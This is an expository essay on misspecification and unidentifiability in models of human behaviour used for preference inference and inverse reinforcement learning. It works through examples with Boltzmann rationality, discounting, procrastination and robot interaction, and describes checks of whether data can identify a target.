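# Choosing between simple and expressive models of human behaviour: misspecification against unidentifiability

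## What it means for a model of human behaviour to be wrong or unlearnable

Economists infer what people want from what they buy, psychologists infer attitudes to risk from the gambles people accept, and developers of AI systems infer a user's goals from clicks, ratings and demonstrations. They cannot infer preferences from behaviour alone, so they need a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person's preferences, beliefs and limitations produce observable choices.

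An analyst seldom commits to one model of behaviour in advance. She picks a family of models, with one model for each setting of some parameters, and uses the data to choose among them. An expressive family can produce more patterns of behaviour than a simple one. A simple family may leave out the way the person really decides, which makes it misspecified. An expressive family may include the true model along with others that predict exactly the same behaviour. It is then unidentifiable, because no amount of the same kind of data can separate those models.

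*A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (Browning, Flegg and Murphy, 2025) describes this tension in mathematical biology, where analysts often simplify a model until they can estimate its parameters and end up with estimates that are precise but wrong. The difficulty is sharper in the study of human preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, and concludes that every practical model of a person will be somewhat wrong.

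### From preferences to choices

Much of the formal work uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a reward function (a number for how much the agent values each state or action) and a discount that gives later rewards less weight. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models a physiotherapy patient this way. The states are stages of recovery, and the actions are exercising or skipping. The rewards include the unpleasantness of the exercise and the value of a working shoulder. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the patient might exercise nine times out of ten in the first stage and six times out of ten later on.

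Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function. Skalse and Abate write the behavioural model as a function *f* from reward functions to policies, so *f*(*R*) is the behaviour the model predicts for a person with reward function *R*. The planner is the part of the model that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes any biases in the person's planning.

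The simplest planner always takes the best action. Since people make mistakes, many IRL algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality instead, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β *Q*\*(*s*, *a*′)), where the sum runs over all available actions *a*′.

Here *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally from then on. The parameter β is the inverse temperature, which sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. For a single choice between two options, X and Z, with utilities *u*(X) and *u*(Z), the formula reduces to

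log [P(X) / P(Z)] = β (*u*(X) − *u*(Z)).

The left side is the log-odds of choosing X, so observed choices depend on the utility gap and the inverse temperature only through their product.

### What a misspecified model converges to

A model family is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the behaviour. In Skalse and Abate's notation, the analyst assumes *f*, the behaviour comes from *g*, and *f* ≠ *g*. For example, most IRL algorithms assume exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ<sup>*t*</sup> for some constant γ below 1, but Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature in favour of hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies it by 1/(1 + *kt*). If *k* = 1, the first step of delay removes half of a reward's weight and the next removes a third of what remains, and no constant γ can reproduce that pattern. Boltzmann rationality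 is also open to doubt. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would need perfect estimates of the value of its actions, which is a strange requirement for a model of human error.

Suppose that an analyst fits a misspecified family to a very large sample. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the parameter value under which the observed data would have been most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied what happens to this estimate when the family does not contain the truth, and found that it still converges to a well-defined limit. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the short version of the argument. Let *g* be the true distribution of the data and *f*(· | θ) the member of the family with parameter θ. As the sample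 grows, the average log-likelihood of θ approaches

E<sub>g</sub>[log *f*(X | θ)] = E<sub>g</sub>[log *g*(X)] − D<sub>KL</sub>(*g* ‖ *f*(· | θ)),

where X is now an observation drawn from *g*. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, E<sub>g</sub>[log(*g*(X) / *f*(X | θ))]. It measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and it is zero only when the two coincide. The term E<sub>g</sub>[log *g*(X)] does not involve θ, so the value that maximises the likelihood is the value that minimises the divergence. If one value θ\* attains the minimum, and some regularity conditions hold, the estimate converges to θ\*. The analyst ends up with the member of her family that lies closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

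White warns that the limit θ\*, the model's best approximation, may not be the right value for the particular parameter an analyst cares about. Shalizi, in a review of White's later monograph on the subject, adds that some forms of misspecification prevent the estimate from converging even to the best approximation. Statisticians can correct the standard errors for misspecification, but the corrected errors measure the scatter of the estimate around θ\*, not the distance from θ\* to the truth. θ\* is also the best approximation only with respect to the data that the analyst observes. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this matters for IRL because machine learning is good at predicting observed signals but has much less to offer on the values of unobserved variables, such as preferences.

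Browning and colleagues show the effect by simulating cells growing back in two dishes after a scratch had cleared the middle of each. They set the true low-density growth rate to 1 per day in both dishes and kept only the overall cell density as data. They then fitted the standard logistic growth curve, which ignores where the cells are, and a flexible alternative that uses a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over smooth curves) to infer from the data how crowding slows growth.

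| Model and dish | Estimate (95% interval), 5 readings per time point | Estimate (95% interval), 200 readings per time point |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, wide scratch | 0.67 (0.65–0.70) | 0.69 (0.69–0.70) |
| Logistic, narrow scratch | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.91 (0.91–0.92) |
| Flexible, wide scratch | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) | 1.00 (0.91–1.05) |
| Flexible, narrow scratch | 0.88 (0.75–1.17) | 1.04 (0.95–1.11) |

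With 200 readings per time point, the logistic intervals are only about 1% as wide as the estimates, and both exclude the true value. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the two dishes held different kinds of cells. The flexible model's intervals are roughly 15% as wide as the estimates and contain the true value each time. Browning and colleagues attribute the remaining width to a gap in the data, since overall density readings contain no information about spatial structure, however many are taken. Studies of human choice have a similar structure, because the analyst also estimates a quantity of interest (a preference) alongside a term whose form she has assumed (how the person errs).

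### When the data cannot single out an answer

A family of models predicts a distribution of data P<sub>θ</sub> at each parameter value θ. The parameter is identifiable if different values always predict different distributions, that is, θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies P<sub>θ₁</sub> ≠ P<sub>θ₂</sub>. Unlimited data of the given kind would then single out one value. The parameter is unidentifiable if two values predict the same distribution. Often the data still narrow the parameter to a set of values, and it is then called partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate apply this idea to IRL by grouping together all the reward functions for which *f*(*R*) is the same policy. An analyst who observes the policy perfectly learns which group contains the true reward function, but nothing about which member of the group it is.

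Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on the data as well as the model, as the blog post *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) stresses. Browning and colleagues show this with a simulated population of cells that grows evenly across a dish. When the cells started at a tenth of the maximum density, even the flexible model gave a usable estimate of the low-density growth rate. When they started at half the maximum, its plausible values for that rate ranged over several orders of magnitude, because the data contained no growth at low density. The logistic model produced a narrow interval from the same data because it assumed a particular growth curve, which was wrong.

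A Bayesian analysis can hide the problem because it returns an answer even when the data don't determine one. The 2014 post gives the example of a parameter between 0 and 1 with a bell-shaped prior distribution, Beta(2,2), and data that carry no information about it. The posterior distribution is also Beta(2,2). It is a proper distribution, with a mean and an interval that the analyst could report, but it comes entirely from the prior.

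### One person in two settings

A small example shows both failures. A person chooses between X and Z in a familiar setting and between Y and Z in an unfamiliar one. Z is the same option in both settings and has the same value to her. She values X at 0.6 more than Z and Y at 1.0 more than Z, so she likes Y best. She chooses more reliably in the familiar setting, where her inverse temperature is 2, than in the unfamiliar one, where it is 0.5. The log-odds are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for X over Z and 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 for Y over Z, so she picks X over Z about 77% of the time and Y over Z about 62% of the time.

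An analyst who sees only these choices might begin with a simple family of models with one inverse temperature for both settings. She can set it to 1, since any other positive value would rescale both utility gaps by the same factor. Her estimates of the gaps then converge to 1.2 for X and 0.5 for Y, so she ranks X above Y. Anyone who used her ranking to choose between X and Y for this person would choose wrongly. More data would make her more confident in the wrong ranking. With 100 choices from each setting, the difference of 0.7 between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.31, so a careful analyst might still hesitate. With 10,000 choices from each, the standard error is about 0.03, and she has no statistical reason to doubt the ranking.

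A test of fit would not help the analyst either, because the simple model reproduces the 77% and the 62% exactly, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice rates is zero. The simple family does not contain the true process, which has two inverse temperatures, but it does contain a model that produces the same choice rates with the wrong preferences. She could detect the error if she used a cruder family that assumed a single choice rate for both settings. With equally many choices from each setting, her estimate would converge to about 70%, and she could see that this matched neither.

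Suppose that she now suspects the truth and gives each setting its own inverse temperature. The richer family contains the true process. It also contains the following, all of which predict log-odds of 1.2 and 0.5:

| Inverse temperature, familiar | Inverse temperature, unfamiliar | Gap, X over Z | Gap, Y over Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Y above X (the truth) |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | X and Y tie |
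| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | X above Y |

The person prefers Y to X if her choices are more than 2.4 times as reliable in the familiar setting as in the unfamiliar one (1.2 divided by 0.5), and she prefers X if the ratio is below 2.4. The true ratio is 4, so she prefers Y, but the choice rates place no limit on the ratio. By switching models, the analyst has avoided a confident error, but the new model cannot rank the two options even though it fits the choice rates perfectly.

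The problem extends well beyond this example. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* notes that any behaviour is consistent with many combinations of preferences and decision procedures. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a reasonable bias towards simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity.

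### Small samples, weak constraints and heavy computation

Practitioners say a rich model "can't be learned" for several reasons, only some of which concern identifiability. The most common is a shortage of data, which textbooks describe through the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the study, and variance is how much the estimates scatter between repetitions. A richer model tends to have less bias but more variance, because it can fit the accidents of a particular sample. Variance shrinks as the sample grows, but the ambiguity between X and Y would remain even if the analyst knew both choice rates exactly.

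Nofshin and colleagues describe a case in which data are scarce. An app that supports a patient through physiotherapy may have tens to hundreds of interactions before the patient loses interest, whereas online learning methods in robotics need thousands. Behavioural scientists have built detailed models of such patients, but these contain too many hidden variables for an AI system to learn from so few interactions. This is a good reason to use a smaller model, but it does not show that the larger one is unidentifiable, because some of those variables might be learnable from a longer record or from data on many patients.

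A parameter can be identifiable in principle and still be nearly impossible to measure. *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models* (Spektor and Kellen, 2018) treats these as separate requirements for models of learning and decision-making: parameters should map one-to-one to predictions, and an analyst should be able to recover them from a reasonable amount of data. For example, a person with a known inverse temperature of 1 chooses between 9 units of reward today and 10 tomorrow. If her daily discount factor is 0.999, she waits 72.9% of the time, and if it is 0.998, she waits 72.7% of the time. The predictions differ, so the parameter is identifiable, but an analyst would need about 200,000 choices for the difference to reach two standard errors.

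Physicists call a model "sloppy" when many combinations of its parameters have little effect on its predictions. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* points out that analysts can often add parameters to a sloppy model without harming its predictions, although measuring most parameter combinations is then infeasible. Such a model may forecast very well, so the difficulty lies in interpreting its parameter values rather than in overfitting.

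Computation is a separate problem, since an identifiable model may still take too long to fit. Browning and colleagues also fitted the full spatial model to the scratched dishes, given the position of the scratch. It took more computation than the flexible non-spatial model but determined the growth rate much more precisely. Faster hardware would help with a model of that kind, but not with the analyst's problem of ranking X and Y.

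### Why the trade-off is only a tendency

We should expect richer models to be harder to identify. If one family of models contains another, every pair of parameter values that the data cannot separate in the smaller family is also in the larger one, which may add new pairs. On the same data, widening a family can therefore increase the ambiguity but never reduce it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives an example of the increase. Its weaker assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, which roughly means that her average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero over time. Many kinds of learner fit this assumption, and under it an observer can generally learn only the preferred action in each state. Under the stronger assumption of Boltzmann rationality, the paper bounds the error in the whole reward function.

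However, a new parameter need not add ambiguity if its effect on the data is distinct from that of the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. In another of Browning and colleagues' simulations, cells moved slowly at first and faster later, and the data recorded both the overall density and the position of the advancing front. A model with a constant speed of movement gave a precise but wrong estimate of the growth rate. A model in which movement could vary freely over time recovered the true rate with about the same precision, because the position of the front carried information about movement that the density readings alone did not.

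Simple models can also be unidentifiable. The one-temperature model of the person choosing among X, Y and Z is unidentifiable until the analyst fixes the inverse temperature by convention, because doubling it and halving both utility gaps leaves every choice rate unchanged. A model of perfect rationality is simpler still, but under it choices reveal even less about how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. A person who never errs takes X over Z every time, whether the gap between them is 0.1 or 10. If she makes Boltzmann errors and the analyst knows her inverse temperature, the analyst can work out the size of the gap from how often she errs.

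## Decide what the model is for

Whether a model is too simple depends on its use. The analyst who ranked X above Y had a model that reproduced both choice rates exactly. It would predict how often this person will pick X or Y over Z next month, in the same two settings, as well as the true model would, but it would lead her to buy the person the wrong present. An analyst may want to predict behaviour under conditions like those in her data, to infer preferences that must hold under new conditions, or to choose an action that will affect the person.

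In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) illustrate part of this distinction with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and she can't learn that from an accurate forecast. They argue that many policy decisions resemble the umbrella decision, so an analyst doesn't always have to solve the harder causal problem.

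### Predicting behaviour in familiar conditions

An analyst who wants a forecast can ignore errors that leave the predicted choices unchanged and ambiguity between parameter values that predict the same choices. The three explanations of the choices among X, Y and Z disagree about what the person likes best, but all predict the same choice rates, so she can forecast with any of them. She still has to balance bias against variance, since either can make a forecast inaccurate.

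The main danger is that conditions change. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of a straight line fitted to data that follow a quadratic curve. Suppose the true relationship is *y* = *x*². If the data lie evenly between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the best line is *y* = *x* − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range. At *x* = 3, the line predicts about 2.8, but the true value is 9. If the data had come from between 2 and 3, the best line would have a slope of 5 instead of 1. A larger sample from the same range would not change the line, so this isn't overfitting.

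### Inferring preferences that must hold in new conditions

An analyst who infers preferences has to estimate something she never observes. In another of Steinhardt's examples, the data record which drinks people bought but not the temperature outside, and people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The fitted model may attribute that preference to another variable that varies with temperature. It may also estimate the utilities of hot and cold drinks as too close together, so that random error can account for the switching. These mistakes need not spoil a forecast for the same shops in the same season, but either could mislead a company opening in a colder city. The stakes are higher in timber auctions, where a designer needs to know what the timber is worth to the bidders to predict their bids under different rules.

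Mistakes about what people know cause similar trouble. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An analyst who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

Some ambiguity is harmless for this use too. The arbitrary scale of the utility gaps doesn't affect the person's ranking of options, although it would matter to an analyst weighing this person's gain against someone else's loss. Ambiguity about how much more reliable the person is in one setting than in the other harms even the ranking, as X and Y showed.

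### Alice and the nine-day task

Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong model can distort an inferred preference. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or waits, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward *R*, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. An IRL algorithm observes her choice each day and has to infer *R*, which represents how much she cares about the task. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

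A fully rational Alice would never do this. If *R* is larger than the cost of the work, waiting only adds to the penalty, so she should work on the first day. If *R* is smaller, she should never work.

A hyperbolic discounter might well wait until the end. Suppose *R* is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and Alice divides the value of anything *t* days away by 1 + *t*. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow seems worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33, because the delay shrinks the −1 for working by more than it shrinks the reward. She puts the task off, expecting to do it tomorrow, and the next day she faces the same comparison. On the ninth day she can't postpone it any longer, and she works because 0.25 is more than she would get by not working.

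Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference with two model families. The "Optimal" family assumes that Alice chooses optimally apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. The "Possibly Discounting" family also allows her to be a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown discount rate. After Alice had waited six days, an analyst using the Optimal family would be very confident that *R* is less than the cost of the work, which means she doesn't care about the task. An analyst using the Possibly Discounting family would never become confident of this, because a discounter who cares about the task also waits.

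When Alice works on the ninth day, the Optimal family's estimate of *R* jumps back to roughly the analyst's prior estimate. Eight days of waiting followed by a day of work matches neither of the patterns that a noiseless optimal agent can produce, so the only explanation left in the family is that Alice's choices are very noisy. But someone who chooses almost at random behaves in much the same way whatever *R* is, so her choices carry almost no information about it.

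Her final estimate looks suitably modest, but she reached it for the wrong reason. She put a regular habit down to chance, so she has no reason to expect Alice to leave the next task to the last day as well. Before reaching that estimate, she was confident for several days in a belief that may have been false. An assistant that shared this belief on day six might have stopped reminding Alice about a paper she badly wanted to finish. The other analyst didn't discover that Alice cared either, but she reasonably remained unsure, since people who care and people who don't can both wait six days. If the analysts had only wanted to predict what Alice would do on day seven, the Optimal family would have done well.

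The richer family also captures uncertainty only among the explanations it contains. It fixes the cost of working, so it leaves out the possibility that some days are harder than others and a patient person is waiting for an easy one. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study a person who gives extra weight to the present and foresees this bias either perfectly or not at all. They prove that, for any degree of the bias, some distribution of daily costs and benefits reproduces any pattern in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches. Completion times alone therefore can't show whether the person is biased, unless the analyst assumes a particular form for that distribution. In one of their examples, the person has no bias (a parameter value of 1), but analysts who assume the wrong form estimate the parameter at between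 0.56 and 0.82.

In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) analysed records of 173 students who had a semester to complete seven hours of research participation, and found several plausible explanations for their delays. Their simulations could produce late work from ordinary exponential discounting, if students felt rewarded only at the end of the semester, or from discounting future effort more steeply than future rewards. Some students also reported that they had waited for interesting studies. The comparison with the data was qualitative, so it doesn't show how common each cause was. The cause may not matter for forecasting a rush before the deadline, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to make the deadline earlier. An earlier deadline could help a student who keeps breaking her own plans but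 would hurt one who was sensibly waiting for a better study.

### Right about 99 days out of 100

High accuracy gives little protection against this kind of mistake. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions. A model that correctly represents her goal and how the work leads to it predicts all of them. But if a small flaw makes this second model wrongly predict that she takes two days off, its accuracy falls to 98%, and an analyst who selects models by accuracy will choose the model that is wrong about what she wants.

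The error shows up when a short cut to the goal appears, because the first model predicts that she will ignore it and carry on with the boring work. Even an analyst who only wanted to predict behaviour would then be wrong, because conditions have changed. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that bear most closely on the reward, in this example those about day 100 and the short cut.

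They also consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than a list of days worked. Someone studying for an exam chooses topics and exercises in ways that make little sense if she merely likes studying, so a model with the right goal should predict these details better. They find this reasonable but point to a similar expectation that failed. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, so models built on parse trees should have predicted text better than n-gram models, which guess the next word from the few words before it. When they wrote, the n-gram models had the better predictive scores. Neural networks have since displaced n-grams, so the example is dated, but it still counts against assuming that the model with the more faithful mechanism will predict better, especially if the mechanism matters only in rare cases.

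Steinhardt proposes a stricter test, under which a parameter value is good if it predicts well across many possible situations, not just the one that supplied the data. He admits it's unclear how to train a model to pass, since nobody observes the situations that didn't happen. The test would expose the 99-day error, but one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples suggests it isn't enough for learning values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of situations. But Steinhardt and Evans think he may not value it at all, and that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

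Whether Bob prefers to smoke depends on what we count as a preference. If a preference is whatever best predicts his choices, then he does. If a preference is a guide to what would help him, the analyst needs a reason to trust some choices over others. One suggestion Steinhardt and Evans discuss is to rely on choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. They regard turning this into a workable algorithm as an open problem.

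### Choosing an action that affects the person

An analyst who intervenes needs to know how the person will respond. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) makes this a design principle for robots, and recommends predicting both what people will do if the robot stays passive and how they would react to each action it might take.

Models that agree on all the existing data can disagree about how a person would react to a change. Suppose the analyst could train the person choosing among X, Y and Z until she was as reliable in the unfamiliar setting as in the familiar one. The three explanations that fit her existing choices equally well predict that, after the training, she would pick Y over Z 88%, 77% or 62% of the time, so the analyst can't tell whether the training is worthwhile. This doesn't matter if the analyst only has to decide whether to give her Y or Z, because Y is better under all three explanations.

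*AToM* (2025), a study of repeated encounters between people and robots, shows how a wrong prediction leads to a wrong action. In its simulations, a person and a robot approach the same doorway. The robot acted badly when it used either of two predictors that missed how people give way. The first assumed that people walk straight towards their goal, which made the robot over-cautious. With the second, the robot tended to wait at the doorway even when the person intended to let it pass, and in one scenario it moved into a collision.

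The model that best predicts people's behaviour isn't always the best one to plan with. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained AI assistants to help a player build a house in Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. An assistant learns by practising with a model of the player, so the researchers built eight models and compared them with real people. Three appear below. Cross entropy measures how improbable the real players' actions were under the model, so lower is better.

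| Model of the player | Cross entropy | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The approximately rational model predicted actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The imitation model predicted single actions best, but its small errors seemed to accumulate over a long game, and it fell well behind real players. The combined model predicted slightly worse than the imitation model but matched real players' overall progress. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with the other models. The models that combined imitation with planning seemed to produce the best assistants.

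This comparison used simulated partners, so it is only moderate evidence about which model is best for helping people. The assistant trained with the combined model later reduced the number of building actions that real players needed, but that study included no assistant trained with a rival player model. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between realism and usefulness in simulated driving and object handovers.

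### How accurate a model for robots and automated driving must be

No model captures everything about how people behave, so designers must choose which parts to get right. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, start from the designer's desired outcome, an interaction that is safe, efficient and satisfying for the person. They argue that the more sensitive this outcome is to some aspect of behaviour, the more accurately the model must capture that aspect. Skalse and Abate formalise a related idea in their theorems on when a wrong behavioural model still yields a good enough reward function.

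Markkula and Dogar compare two kitchen robots. One made tea with a person, and the work went smoothly if the person could quickly tell what the robot was about to do. Its designers benefited from an accurate model of how people interpret motion, but a model of arm movements would have made no difference, because people could choose how to move. The other robot unloaded a dish rack and handed over the dishes, and its designers needed a model of arm movements.

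What a driving model needs to capture depends on the situation. When one car follows another, the details of how drivers judge distance may hardly matter, as long as the simulated cars keep to typical speeds and gaps. But if the simulated drivers never react late or brake hard, an automated car that relies on the model to predict the driver ahead might not be defensive enough. Markkula and Dogar suspect that designers could fix this by including rare extremes in the range of simulated speeds and reactions, without a detailed theory of attention. Merging is harder to simplify, because the model probably needs drivers who keep consistent goals, signal their intentions and make room for others. Nobody yet knows how best to model all of this.

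The consequences of an error matter as well. Markkula and Dogar distinguish the actions a person would prefer from the wider set she could manage. A domestic robot with a poor model of how people pass each other in a room may force someone into an action she would not prefer, and the designers then have to revise the model. An automated car with a poor model may leave another road user with no action she can manage in time.

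This argument is not a reason to prefer theory to machine learning. A learned model is good enough if it captures the behaviour that the outcome is sensitive to. But the designer can't know whether it does until someone has identified that behaviour, and the model doesn't identify it. A high average score doesn't settle the question, because a model can get one from thousands of uneventful minutes of car-following.

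Designers can begin by asking how far they could simplify an aspect of behaviour without changing how encounters between people turn out. Markkula and Dogar treat the answers as hypotheses and propose testing them by removing parts of a model and measuring what changes. If designers run these tests only in simulation, the results depend on the model they are trying to check. A simulation without late braking can't show that late braking matters, so designers also need observations of real traffic and experiments with real people.

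## Check whether the data can reveal what is wanted

Once an analyst knows what her model is for, she can check whether her data could ever determine the quantity she needs, often before she collects any. She starts by naming that target, which might be a reward, a ranking or a decision about which kind of help to offer. She then looks for changes to the parameters that leave all the predicted behaviour the same, and checks whether any of them change the target. The ambiguity is harmless if none do, but otherwise more data of the same kind won't determine the target.

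The person in the example chose between X and Z in a familiar setting and between Y and Z in an unfamiliar one. Her choice rates stay the same only if any change in an inverse temperature offsets the change in the matching utility gap. Both gaps stay positive under these changes, so the analyst can conclude that she prefers X to Z and Y to Z. The ranking of X and Y can change, so the analyst can't infer it from her choice rates.

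Skalse and Abate state this test in general terms. Let *f* turn a reward function into the data that an analyst would observe, and let *g* turn it into her target. The data are sufficient if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). Processing can't make insufficient data sufficient, so an analyst who can't rank X and Y from the exact choice rates can't rank them from a summary of those rates either. Skalse and Abate also measure the ambiguity by the greatest distance between two reward functions that fit the same data. An analyst can similarly record the range of her target over all the parameter values that fit.

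In a small model, she can find the harmless and harmful changes by writing out the predictions and looking for parameters that only appear in combination. She can also compare the number of parameters with the number of choice rates, since two choice rates can't determine two inverse temperatures and two gaps. For a larger model, software can compute how each prediction responds to a small change in each parameter, and search for combinations of changes that cancel out. But this method misses distant parameter values that make the same predictions. For example, an inverse temperature of −2 and a gap of −0.6 also predict log-odds of 1.2 for X over Z. They describe someone who likes Z better but usually picks the option they like less. Choice rates can't rule this person out, so the analyst did so by assuming that inverse temperatures are positive.

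### A distant goal and a nearby distractor

Suppose a person chooses between a distractor worth 0.5 now and a goal worth *R* that lies *t* steps away. She discounts exponentially by a factor γ per step and never errs, so she pursues the goal whenever γ<sup>*t*</sup>*R* is more than 0.5. The analyst sees what she chooses at every distance and wants to know *R*.

An impatient person with a discount factor of 0.8 who values a goal at 1 would make the same choices as a more patient person with a discount factor of 0.95 who values it at 0.6.

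| Steps to the goal | Value now, impatient person | Value now, lukewarm person | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | Goal |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.54 | Goal |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.514 | Goal |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.49 | Distractor |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | Distractor |

The value of the goal keeps falling with distance, so both people also take the distractor at every distance beyond five. From these choices, the analyst can infer only that γ³*R* is above 0.5 and γ⁴*R* is below it. If γ is 0.99, *R* must be about 0.52, and if γ is 0.5, *R* must be between 4 and 8. Any value of *R* above 0.5 fits the choices for some discount factor.

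A distractor worth 0.7 distinguishes the two people when the goal is one step away. The impatient person still pursues the goal, because 0.8 is more than 0.7, while the lukewarm person takes the distractor. The impatient person would give in to this larger distractor when the goal is two steps away. An analyst who saw that choice and combined it with the earlier ones could narrow *R* to between 0.78 and 1.37.

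The difference matters if someone wants to help. Suppose the goal is ten steps away, the distractor is again worth 0.5, and a single choice commits the person to one or the other. An assistant could arrange for 60% of the goal's reward to arrive after the first step. This raises the value of pursuing the goal from 0.11 to 0.52 for the impatient person, who now chooses it, but only from 0.36 to 0.49 for the lukewarm person, who still chooses the distractor. If the assistant instead adds a bonus of 0.25 at the end, the lukewarm person's value rises to 0.51 and she pursues the goal, while the impatient person's rises only to 0.13. Bringing the whole goal within three steps would work for both, and the analyst already knows this because the original choices cover that case.

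Without discounting, the impatient person loses 0.5 each time she takes the smaller distractor, and the lukewarm person loses 0.1. If the assistant regards steep discounting as a mistake, it has much more reason to help the impatient person. But if it regards her discounting as part of what she wants, neither person is making a mistake.

### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

An analyst can use algebra to work out what unlimited data could reveal. To find out what a realistic sample could reveal, she can choose parameter values, simulate a data set of the size she expects, fit the model to it, and see whether she recovers those values.

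Suppose the person now makes Boltzmann errors with an inverse temperature of 5, which the analyst knows. The log-odds that the person pursues the goal are then 5(γ<sup>*t*</sup>*R* − 0.5). The analyst plans to observe 100 choices at one step from the goal and 100 at three steps. If she simulated the impatient person many times, then by the usual large-sample formulas her estimates of *R* would scatter around 1 with a standard error of about 0.10, and her estimates of γ around 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.04. That would be enough to tell the impatient person from the lukewarm one. With ten choices at each distance, the standard error of *R* would be about 0.33, and the analyst would often confuse the two.

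Recovery can be good even when the model is wrong, because the same model generates the data and fits them. The analyst who assumed one inverse temperature for both settings could simulate from her model, recover its parameters perfectly, and still rank X above Y. Recovery also tests only the parameter values she simulates. If her fitting program starts its search at the true values, it may stay there even though many others fit equally well, so she should start it elsewhere. Poor recovery may come from a small sample or a failed search rather than an unidentifiable model, and repeating the simulation with far more data helps to tell these causes apart.

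A profile likelihood shows more directly how tightly the data constrain a parameter. The analyst fixes *R* at a series of values, refits everything else at each one, and plots the best likelihood. For the person who never errs, the plot is flat above 0.5, because every such *R* can be paired with a discount factor that explains all that person's choices. For the person who makes Boltzmann errors, the plot has a peak. It's best to profile the target itself. In the example of X, Y and Z, the profile of each inverse temperature is flat, but the data still determine whether X is better than Z. A profile can mislead if the search misses a second peak, or if a wrong assumption creates a sharp one. Browning and colleagues got narrow intervals from the logistic growth curve because of such an assumption.

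Analysts who use Bayesian methods often look at the correlations between parameters in the posterior distribution. With the 200 choices above and a broad prior, γ and *R* would have a correlation of about −0.88, since a higher discount factor combined with a lower reward predicts similar choices. This correlation is a useful warning, but the model is identifiable and a larger sample would pin down both parameters. A parameter that has no effect on the data may show no correlation with anything, because its posterior is just its prior. Correlations also describe straight-line relationships, so they can understate a curved one. A sampling program that explores one region of good fit may never find another. Rerunning the analysis with a different prior reveals some of these problems, because an answer that changes with the prior isn't determined by the data.

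### Reward functions that produce the same policy

The goal example has two unknown numbers, whereas the reward function in an MDP can assign a different number to every combination of state, action and next state. Behaviour leaves much of this function undetermined even if the analyst knows the discount, the transition probabilities and the planner. Skalse and Abate characterise this ambiguity for optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation.

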